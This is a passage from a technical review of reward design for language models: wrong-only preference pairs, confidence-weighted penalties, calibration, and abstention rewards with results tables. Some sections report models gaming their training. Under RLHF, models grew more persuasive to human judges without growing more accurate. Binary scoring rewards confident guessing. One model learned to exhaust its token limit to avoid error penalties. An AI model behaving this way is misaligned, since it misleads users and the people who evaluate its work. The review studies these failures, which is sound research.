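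In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to Yao and colleagues' question. They took 3,500 mathematics problems, paired responses from a 4-billion-parameter model in all four combinations of right and wrong, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set. The untrained model scored about 71.1%. Training on right-over-wrong pairs raised this to 73.0%, and training on wrong-over-wrong pairs raised it to 71.9%. Pairs that preferred the wrong answer to the right one also brought a gain. Because the researchers built the pairs by correctness alone, they apparently had no basis for preferring either response in a wrong-over-wrong pair. That set is therefore close to the missing coin-toss control, yet training on it still produced a gain of 0.8 points, compared with 1.9 for right-over-wrong pairs.

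Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. In a separate experiment, 5,000 pairs chosen for a wide gap in reasoning quality did about as well as the full 16,500. But their conclusion fits the reversed pairs poorly, because right answers presumably come with better reasoning on average, so training against them should have hurt performance. A general benefit from DPO seems a simpler explanation. The result may differ from Geng and colleagues' because the rejected responses in their reversed condition were the trained model's own.

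On this evidence, a small part of the benefit probably comes from the ranking, and wrong-only pairs are a fallback for questions where no right answer is available. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports this. It finds that the quality of the preferred response affects the results far more than that of the rejected one, and in a wrong-only pair the preferred response is always wrong.

### What human preferences rank errors by

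Developers were ranking wrong answers long before anyone proposed it as a method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Nobody checks that either response is right, so on hard questions annotators mostly compare one wrong answer with another. If the two responses are independent, both are wrong in 64% of pairs when the model is right 20% of the time, compared with 4% when it is right 80% of the time.

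An annotator who knows the correct dose will prefer 255 mg to 2,500 mg, but one who doesn't has to judge by something else, such as which response has the better explanation. The best-known evidence that models learn to exploit this comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and had people judge the results within three to ten minutes. Training made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs as correct rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

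The story experiment now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model never received the story. The model in training received only the beginning, which in 86 to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer, so it could learn only to persuade. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model for training and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did this for only one of the experiments and didn't repeat the study with human judges.

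In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the story from the reward model because real annotators don't have time to check long sources. That is true of much annotation work, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. Even with both restrictions back in place, the newer model's accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, although it learned little. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. The comparison does support the claim that a judge rewards accuracy when it has access to the source and may not otherwise.

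Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, people often chose "unsure" because the explanations were unconvincing. Ranking by approval would have given these models little credit for their extra right answers.

A judge that doesn't know the answer can also reward confident wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested various reward models on responses that stated a confidence score, and all of them favored high scores, some much more than others. Models trained with human feedback also stated overconfident scores on all five datasets tested. A reward model with a strong bias toward confidence could rank an unqualified "2,500 mg" above "255 mg, but I am only 60% sure". That ranking would favor the less accurate dose and train the model not to express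 doubt.

Annotators' inconsistency also skews ratings in a particular direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The average rating moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, whereas removing pure noise should have shifted it very little.

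Whether a judge's mistakes are random or biased matters more than how many there are. Suppose a judge is right about 70% of pairs and its mistakes are random. The 30% it gets wrong cancel out 30% that it gets right, and the remaining 40% still push the model in the right direction, only more slowly. This may be one reason Yao and colleagues' noisier rankings did so little harm. But if the judge is still right about 70% of pairs and nearly always prefers the worse answer when that answer sounds more confident, those pairs push the model in the wrong direction, and more data strengthens the push.

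*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random and length-based labeling errors in an experiment with DPO. Reversing 40% of the preference pairs at random lowered the trained model's accuracy at predicting human preferences from 63.3% to 57.0%. Reversing only 10%, chosen by length, lowered it to 51.7%, barely better than chance. A developer who wants to train on ranked errors therefore learns little from a judge's overall accuracy. Checking the judge on pairs where the worse answer is longer or more confident is more useful.

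## Heavier penalties for errors the model finds probable

The training software already computes how probable each response is under the model. A designer can scale the penalty for a wrong response to that probability, which penalizes confident errors more than doubtful ones without using a judge or asking the model to state its confidence. Probable errors are also the ones users will see most often. But the most probable error is sometimes a near-miss, and this method would then penalize it more than worse errors.

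### Errors that become likelier during training

Under a binary reward, GRPO gives all the wrong responses in a group the same negative advantage, so one might expect every error to become rarer. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, found that some become more common. For each wrong response they computed

c = log(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the starting model)

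which is positive if training has made the response likelier. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems, a substantial share of its wrong responses came to have a clearly positive c. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, saw something similar in a smaller model, whose average token probability approached 100% in right and wrong responses alike. GRPO reinforces every token of a successful response, and wrong responses that share those tokens presumably rise with them.

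Part of this pattern would appear even if training were working well. Suppose a model starts with 40% on 250 mg (the correct answer), 30% on 255 mg and 30% on 2,500 mg, and training changes these to 60%, 35% and 5%. Errors have fallen from 60% to 40% of answers, but seven in eight of the remaining errors are 255 mg, which has become more likely. A model mostly produces responses whose probability has risen, so many of its errors will have a positive c even as it improves.

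Xu and colleagues' method, ACE, enlarges the penalty for such errors:

penalty = GRPO's penalty × (1 + α × log(1 + probability now ÷ probability at the start))

With α at its default of 1, an error that has become 7.4 times as likely (c = 2) gets 3.13 times the usual penalty. An error whose probability hasn't changed gets 1.69 times, and one that has become a twentieth as likely gets 1.05 times. In a group with one correct and three wrong responses, an error's usual advantage of −0.58 becomes −1.81, −0.98 or −0.61 in these three cases. Correct responses keep their usual advantage.

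They trained three models with eight responses per problem and tested them on 500 competition problems. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, ACE | pass@32, untrained | pass@32, GRPO | pass@32, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.4 | 74.2 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 69.4 | 70.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.9 | 54.1 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

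With one attempt, ACE's gain was about a point, and the margins of error overlapped. ACE had a larger effect on the variety of approaches the models tried. After GRPO, all three models solved fewer problems in 32 attempts than before training, because they kept trying the same few approaches. ACE reversed that loss in the two Qwen models and recovered less than half of it in Llama. On a second test of only 30 problems, the pass@32 gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 2.7 points, or less than one problem. A stronger penalty, with α at 5, lowered pass@1 to 72.4%, below plain GRPO.

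### A penalty derived from the odds

ACE multiplies GRPO's penalty, which is zero when every answer in a group is wrong, so it provides no training signal from those groups. Feng and colleagues designed their method, LENS, to use those groups.

If a question has one correct answer, an ideal model would give that answer 100% probability and every other answer 0%, so the probability π that a model gives an answer can serve as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. If a question has several correct answers, the ideal model splits its probability evenly among them, and the estimate becomes π ÷ D, where D is 1 divided by the number of correct answers. To fit these estimates to a checker's verdicts, a statistician would maximize log(π ÷ D) for right answers and log(1 − π ÷ D) for wrong ones.

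The derivative of log(1 − π ÷ D) is −1 ÷ (D − π) times the derivative of π, which is the same as −π ÷ (D − π) times the derivative of log π. Reinforcement learning multiplies the derivative of log π by the reward. Fitting the verdicts is therefore equivalent to training with these rewards:

right answer: 1

wrong answer: −π ÷ (D − π)

With one correct answer, D is 1 and the penalty for a wrong answer equals the odds the model assigns to it. The penalty is 1.5 for a wrong answer with a probability of 60%, 0.43 for one with 30%, and 0.05 for one with 5%.

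In practice D is unknown. Feng and colleagues estimate it from any right responses in the group and never set it below twice the group's highest probability, which caps the penalty at 1. They then divide the penalty by the group size, so that a wrong response never gets a positive advantage when the group also contains a right one. This guarantee doesn't hold for all-wrong groups, which are weighted a quarter as much as other groups.

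On the MATH test of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached a pass@1 of 56.6% after training with LENS, compared with 54.1% after training with plain GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B reached 68.6% with LENS and 67.1% with GRPO. Pass@16 was also higher with LENS, at 75.3% against 72.7% for Llama and 84.4% against 82.7% for Qwen. These figures are averages over two runs. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, where all-wrong groups are most common. In a single run on another training set, Llama scored 56.9% with GRPO, 57.4% with errors reweighted only in groups that also had a right response, 58.1% with errors reweighted only in all-wrong groups, and 58.6% with both.

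### The probability of a text is not belief in its answer

Both methods use the probability of a whole response, including its reasoning and exact wording. A model that answers 255 mg 60% of the time may reach that answer through a thousand explanations, each with a tiny probability. Long responses are improbable whatever they claim. If a model gives each token of a 500-token response an average probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 10²³. At 80% per token, it is about 1 in 10⁴⁸. If penalties were weighted by these raw probabilities, one response in a group would receive nearly all the penalty.

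Feng and colleagues therefore use the average probability per token (a geometric mean), and Xu and colleagues divide c by the number of tokens. This makes long and short responses comparable, but it weakens the effect of the tokens that matter. Suppose training raises the probability of the token that gives the wrong dose from 10% to 90% in a 500-token response and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. After dividing by 500, ACE's multiplier rises only from 1.693 to 1.695.

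The division also narrows the range of penalties. If the starting model gave the tokens of a response an average probability of 80%, training can raise that average by at most a quarter, so the multiplier can't exceed 1.81. In that case, ACE enlarges the penalty by 70 to 80% for every response that has kept or gained probability. Xu and colleagues did not compare it with a uniform increase of that size. A version that enlarges the penalty only for errors that have become likelier had a pass@32 of 93.1%, compared with 91.3% for GRPO and 94.3% for the full method. Targeting those errors seems to help, but the full method, which scored higher still, also raises the penalty for errors that haven't become likelier.

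*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that choose from listed options and give each one a probability, which removes the problem of wording. A developer can then reward each choice with 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. A wrong option with a probability of 60% loses 0.6, and one with 30% loses 0.3. On average, this reward changes the model in the same direction as the Brier score, so it favors accurate probabilities as well as correct choices. Neither ACE nor LENS has this property for free text.

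### Penalizing every error equally

A much simpler method also preserves variety. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems using only its wrong responses. Each got a reward of −1, whatever its probability. They didn't subtract the group's mean, so all-wrong groups contributed too. These are the results on the MATH test:

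| Training signal | pass@1 | pass@32 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 63.2 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Right responses only | 74.1 | 87.9 | 91.2 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 92.3 | 95.5 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| Wrong responses, plus right ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 94.1 | 96.7 |

Zhu and colleagues found that training only with penalties for wrong answers nearly matched GRPO on the first attempt and preserved the untrained model's success rate over 256 attempts. Rewarding only right answers concentrated probability on solutions the model had already found. Penalizing a wrong token instead spreads the freed probability over the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. If the model is penalized for 255 mg and its next most likely answer is the correct 250 mg, the penalty helps, but if it is 2,500 mg, that overdose gains the most probability.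 The method therefore depends on what the model learned beforehand, and Zhu and colleagues tested mainly Qwen models, which are strong in mathematics.

Their uniform penalty raised pass@32 by 1.8 points over GRPO, compared with 3.0 for ACE on the same starting model. The training data and test settings differed, so the extra 1.2 points may not come from ACE's use of confidence. Feng and colleagues compared LENS only with GRPO, so giving every response in an all-wrong group the same penalty might have worked just as well.

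Zhu and colleagues' analysis also shows that ordinary training only weakly corrects the errors to which a model assigns the highest probability. Each time the model produces a wrong token, the push against it is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. That factor is 0.4 for a token with a probability of 60% and 0.01 for one with 99%. Even if ACE tripled the penalty on the second token, it would get less than a tenth of the push on the first. Zhu and colleagues see this as useful protection for grammar and common knowledge, which also appear in wrong responses. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes the same effect at low probabilities, where wrong responses have a disproportionately large influence on the update.

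Heavier penalties can also harm the model. Zhu and colleagues found that training only on errors lowered performance after a few hundred steps, while keeping right responses at a tenth of the weight avoided the decline. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a worse outcome in models trained to use search tools, whose language degraded. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training, and well-formed sentences were repeatedly penalized because the final answers were wrong.

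### When the probable error is nearly right

A model with some knowledge of a subject tends to make plausible errors, so a penalty scaled to probability can fall hardest on near-misses. LENS can even reinforce a worse error. Suppose three of four responses give a dose of 255 mg, a near-miss with a probability of 60%, and the fourth gives 2,500 mg, an overdose with a probability of 30%. If each dose is a single token, the rewards are −0.25 for each near-miss and −0.083 for the overdose. Subtracting the mean changes these to −0.04 and +0.125, so training makes the overdose more likely because its lower probability led to a smaller penalty.

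In mathematics, moving a model away from a probable wrong answer may be worthwhile even if other errors become more likely, since any new approach could turn out to be right. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that this tradeoff is often worthwhile. But on a question about doses, the errors that become more likely may be dangerous.

Penalizing nearly correct responses can also keep correct ones from becoming more likely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a fresh copy of a model one GRPO update on each question, then measured how much the probability of its correct responses rose. On some questions it barely rose or fell. Removing the penalties for wrong responses made the gain several times larger on many of these questions. The penalized responses were often nearly correct, or had the right answer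 in the wrong format, so penalizing them also lowered the probability of steps they shared with correct responses.

Removing penalties altogether lowered average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens where it most harmed correct responses, which improved results in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their method spares the correct steps in a wrong response, while ACE and LENS penalize every token in it by the same factor.

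### Confidence without calibration or abstention

Xu, Feng, Zhu and their colleagues didn't measure calibration, although two of these three methods are about confidence. Xu and colleagues report that ACE reduced the share of wrong responses with a positive c, but that is the quantity the method penalizes. The reduction doesn't show whether a user could trust answers the model gives with 90% confidence more than those it gives with 60%.

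This omission matters because GRPO often leaves models overconfident. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO gave 3% better accuracy on average than training directly on the correct answers, but most predictions from the GRPO-trained models had a confidence near 100%. Direct training gave more reliable confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* found the same contrast in Qwen3-4B models trained each way on identical data.

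More varied responses might keep right and wrong ones easier to tell apart. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that GRPO raised the average token probability of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a reward for varied token choices weakened both effects. ACE and training on errors alone also preserve variety, so they may help in the same way, but nobody has checked this.

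None of the three studies measured abstention either, and the two confidence-based penalties could discourage it. A checker that accepts only the correct dose marks "I don't know" as wrong. If training had made that response more likely, ACE would count it as an overconfident error and penalize it more heavily. If every answer in a group was wrong and "I don't know" was the most probable, LENS would penalize it more than the overdose.

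## Rewards that let the model decline to answer

Like ACE and LENS, an ordinary binary reward treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so training discourages it. The obvious remedy is a third reward value that scores an abstention below a correct answer and above a wrong one. This affects only the choice between answering and declining, so all wrong answers still get the same reward. An answer of 255 mg scores the same as one of 2,500 mg, and so does "2,500 mg, but I am only 30% sure".

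### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that binary scoring is a main reason why models still confidently state falsehoods. An answer with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Their proof assumes only that abstentions score 0 and that some answer scores 1. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer must then have some chance of being right, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

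They illustrate the downside with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions twice, once as written and once with an added instruction to make its best guess. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
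| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini by accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini's results when told to guess show how well it had chosen when to abstain. It answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, which raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra guesses were therefore right, compared with 43% of its answers when it was free to abstain.

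Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine grade each item as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a response with hallucinations.

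The survey shows how popular benchmarks score abstentions. It is less clear how strongly those scores influence developers, and GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though its caution lowered its accuracy. In reinforcement learning, a binary reward pushes the model toward guessing regardless of that influence, because the training algorithm optimizes the reward directly.

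### Stating the price of an error

An error penalty removes the incentive to guess, but developers are unlikely to agree on its size, because a wrong dose may kill someone while a wrong acronym does little harm. The 2025 preprint of the same work, *Why language models hallucinate*, proposes stating the penalty in the question. The prompt includes a confidence target t and the scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. A model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

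Stating the target in the prompt also makes models easier to compare. If the prompt doesn't give the penalty for wrong answers, a model that declines often does better when the penalty is large and a model that rarely declines does better when it is small, and no imperfect model can be best in both cases. If the prompt gives the target, a single model can be best at every setting by adjusting how often it declines. An evaluator can check whether a model adjusts by comparing its right, wrong and declined answers across targets, without asking it for a probability.

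Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Merely stating a penalty of 1 improved every model's score on SimpleQA. GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models could therefore already adjust their behavior somewhat, but at penalties of 3 and 9 (targets of 75% and 90%), all four scored below the zero they would have earned by answering "I don't know" to every question.

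Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. With the plain questions, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, which would discourage a developer who reports accuracy from using it. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, it raised the score by 7 to 23 points. They add that with a stated target, the safeguard helps even when errors carry no penalty. That comparison is less convincing because they used a different safeguard for it, which picks the better of the two answers and never declines.

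Users rarely write a confidence target into a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declines when it should only if the prompt includes a target may guess when a patient asks for a drug dose. A developer could put a default target in the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, but would still have to choose the number.

### Training at one fixed price

The simplest training signal of this kind gives wrong answers the same penalty on every question. TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and trains with GRPO. Under this reward, answering earns more than abstaining, on average, only when the model has a better than 50% chance of being right. Reinforced Hesitation, by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, uses the same form of reward but trains a separate model for each size of penalty,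 so a developer who needs a cautious model for medicine and a bold one for quizzes has to train both.

He et al. reran TruthRL with a 4-billion-parameter model and then gave it prompts with targets from 10% to 90%. The model's accuracy and abstention rate barely changed, as one would expect, because its training hadn't linked the reward to the target in the prompt.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, and varied the reward r for abstaining. Answering with probability q of being right gives an average reward of 2q − 1, so it beats abstaining when q is above (1 + r)/2. The team trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives percentages of test questions.

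| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

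The results follow the arithmetic fairly closely. When the reward for declining was −0.5, the break-even chance equaled that of a blind guess among four options, and neither model ever declined. At 0.3, Qwen's right and wrong answers each fell by about 17 points compared with the untrained model. It would therefore have got about half of the newly declined questions right, which is below the 65% break-even point. Of the questions it still answered, it got 82% right.

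The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the abstention reward clearly mattered, even though GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which erases the size of a penalty in groups with only two outcomes. The size still has an effect in groups that mix right answers, errors and abstentions. Such groups were presumably more common than usual, because "I don't know" was one of five listed options and both models already used it.

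Granite collapsed into constant abstention, which was a reasonable policy under this reward. A model that always declines gets 0.3 per question. Granite's behavior in the row above, with 15% right, 6% wrong and 78% declined, would have averaged 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.78 × 0.3 = 0.324. Picking out the questions it could answer would therefore have gained only 0.024 per question. Collapse is also hard to undo, because a group in which every response is "I don't know" gives no training signal.

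On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, the untrained Granite declined too rarely for GRPO to reinforce abstention, since GRPO can only reinforce responses the model samples. It declined 0.03% of the time, so about one in 400 groups of eight responses would have contained an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25 per abstention, the model was right on 66% of problems, wrong on 34%, and never declined.

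To get past this, Jha and colleagues first trained the model to imitate abstentions by replacing a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 per abstention, the model was right on 35% of problems, wrong on 26% and declined 39%. They count this as a success because the untrained model was wrong on 54%, 28 points more. The result looks much worse next to the model trained without the imitation step, which never declined. The abstaining model's error rate was 8 points lower, but its share of right answers was 31 points lower. With abstentions still scored at −0.5, it averaged a reward of −0.105 per problem, compared with 0.32 for the model that never declined.

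Choosing the imitation examples more carefully didn't help. When Jha and colleagues used "I don't know" as the example answer only for problems the untrained model had got wrong, the model declined about 60% of the time after the imitation step and never recovered. With an abstention reward of −0.95, which penalizes declining almost as heavily as an error, it declined 5.4% of problems but was right on 25.2%, about half the untrained model's rate. The imitation step apparently made the model worse at mathematics as well as teaching it to decline.

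### One model for every target

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to train one model to follow any target. In their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, they drew a random target t between 0 and 1 for each training question, stated it in the prompt using the 2025 preprint's wording, and scored errors at −t/(1 − t). They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on a 2024 competition.

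The model made fewer errors as training went on, but it declined about equally often at every target. It declined too much even at a target of 0, where it should always guess, so its accuracy fell below that of a model trained with a binary reward. Wu and colleagues called the experiments preliminary, blamed noise from mixing so many targets, and turned to stated confidence instead. The Reinforced Hesitation paper offers another explanation, that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every attitude to risk.

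He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty in most groups. Doubling the group size to sixteen, in the hope of getting more groups with all three outcomes, didn't rescue the original method. Their own method, RLEC, leaves out the division. To keep questions with high targets from dominating training, it multiplies all three rewards for a question by (1 − p)^b, where p is the target:

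right answer: (1 − p)^b

wrong answer: −p(1 − p)^(b − 1)

abstention: 0

Multiplying all the rewards for a question by the same positive number doesn't change the break-even point. A model with a chance q of being right earns (1 − p)^(b − 1) × (q − p) on average by answering, which is positive exactly when q is above p. The exponent b only sets how much weight high targets get:

| Target | Right / wrong at b = 0 | Right / wrong at b = 0.5 | Right / wrong at b = 1 |
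|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 / −0.11 | 0.95 / −0.11 | 0.9 / −0.1 |
| 50% | 1 / −1 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 90% | 1 / −9 | 0.32 / −2.85 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

At b = 1 the rewards stay small, but the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 at every target. So in a group without abstentions, the advantages are the same for a 10% target as for a 90% one, much as they were with the division. He and colleagues found that a model trained with b fixed at 1 barely distinguished the targets. With b fixed at 0, it distinguished them early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. RLEC therefore raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model first learns to distinguish the targets and its abstention rate steadies later.

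The training set contained 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, which rely on accompanying passages, some of the needed ones missing. One question in ten had a target of 0 and a plain binary reward. The rest had targets of up to 90%. Across eight tests, as the target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate increased from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. As shares of all questions, wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10% and right answers from 55% to 41%.

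When the target was 0 and the model had to answer every question, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model trained with a binary reward. The ability to decline therefore reduced its accuracy little, if at all, which makes the capacity explanation for the earlier failure hard to defend.

The evidence for the schedule is weaker than the evidence for removing the division. In the final tests, versions with b fixed at 0 or 0.5 came closer to the requested accuracy than the schedule did, but He and colleagues preferred the schedule because it preserved slightly more accuracy when the model had to answer. Much of that advantage came from a competition with 30 problems, and they trained each version only once.

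### Where accuracy misses the target

At a target of 90%, the smaller model's 81% is 9 points short, and the average hides much larger failures. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the target, averaged over targets from 0 to 90%, for models of 4 and 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Accuracy if forced to answer, 4B | Average shortfall, 4B | Accuracy if forced to answer, 30B | Average shortfall, 30B |
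|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.2% | 0 | 94.8% | 0 |
| HotpotQA (passages supplied) | 67.6% | 1.0 points | 66.6% | 0.9 points |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.2% | 15.7 points | 47.1% | 7.2 points |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 14.2% | 25.9 points | 20.0% | 20.9 points |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | 4.8% | 38.1 points | 8.3% | 36.8 points |

The zeros for school mathematics are easy to achieve, because a model that is right 92% of the time meets every target up to 90% without declining any questions. SimpleQA-Verified is the harder test of self-knowledge. The smaller model's average shortfall there would have been about 41 points if it had answered every question. It declined many, but the shortfall was still 38 points, so the answers it gave were hardly more reliable than the ones it withheld.

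One likely reason is the training data. With HotpotQA, a model can learn to decline when a passage is missing. A question about an obscure fact offers no such cue, so the model has to detect a gap in its own memory. Control over accuracy was much finer on competition mathematics, where the model could check its reasoning. He and colleagues varied the target accuracy in steps of one percentage point, and the model generally met or exceeded it. As the target rose from low values, wrong answers disappeared while the number of right ones stayed almost constant.

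The same target can therefore produce different accuracy in different subjects. A user who asks for 90% accuracy may get it on algebra problems but get much less on questions about rare drugs, and can't tell which from the model's willingness to answer.

### Avoiding answers before learning to find them

A model that is bad at a task can avoid penalties without saying "I don't know". *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies models that must finish within a fixed number of tokens. A response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer scores 0, so it scores higher than a wrong answer whenever errors are penalized.

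Suppose three responses to a hard question are wrong and the fourth runs out of tokens. A binary reward gives all four 0, so the model learns nothing from them. If wrong answers are instead penalized by 1, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, and after subtracting the mean, the unfinished response gets an advantage of +0.75. The update trains the model to keep writing until it runs out of tokens. Chen and Li show that an unfinished response gets a positive advantage on average whenever fewer than half of the submitted answers to that question are right. With a penalty of 0.25, this threshold drops to 20%.

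They trained Qwen3-8B on 400 mathematics problems and tested it with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. These are the percentages on 500 test problems of a similar kind:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Cut off by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 10.6 | |
| Binary reward | 41.4 | 18.9 | 36.1 |
| Error penalty of 0.25 | 33.8 | 15.6 | 46.2 |
| Error penalty of 1 | 29.4 | 10.2 | 58.2 |

The penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors compared with the binary reward. But it changed almost nothing compared with the untrained model, so most of the avoided errors came from answers the model had never learned to attempt. The penalty looked better on a harder set of 300 problems, where the penalized model got 25.0% right and 19.7% wrong, compared with 29.3% and 30.3% under the binary reward. That makes it the better model if a wrong answer counts against it as much as a right answer counts for it.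 Each penalty result comes from a single training run.

Chen and Li also analyze a simplified model of the process. Let a be the probability that the model submits an answer, q the probability that a submitted answer is right, and λ the error penalty. The two change during training according to

rate of change of a = a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)q − λ]

rate of change of q = κ(1 + λ) × a × q(1 − q)

where κ sets how fast the model learns to solve problems relative to how fast it learns whether to attempt them. The first line makes attempts rarer as long as q is below λ/(1 + λ), the usual break-even point. The second line makes q improve in proportion to a, because the model learns only from problems it attempts. Training is then a race between the two. With a penalty of 1, κ at 0.5 and 20% of submitted answers right at the start, the model recovers only if it begins by attempting more than 36% of problems.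 If it begins at 50%, it ends up solving everything. If it begins at 25%, its attempts die out and its accuracy sticks at about 31%. With no penalty, it always recovers.

The theorem leaves out nearly everything about a real language model, but the order of events it describes is plausible, and it suggests introducing penalties only after the model has become reasonably good. RLEC may have avoided the problem because many of its training questions had low targets or none, so it kept rewarding attempts on hard questions. A designer could also score unfinished responses below explicit abstentions. Chen and Li give both the same reward, and when they offered "I don't know" as an option in training, the model used it on only 0.6% of the 500 test problems, though on 10% of the harder set.

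### Leaving the decision to a filter

A developer can also train the model with a plain binary reward, let it guess, and have a separate program decide which guesses to show. Chen and Li's filter takes the 10% of tokens in the written answer to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, averages how improbable they were, and withholds the answer if the average is too high. The developer sets the cutoff using problems with known answers. With 300 such problems and a limit of 6.5% wrong answers, the cutoff may let through at most 18 wrong answers.

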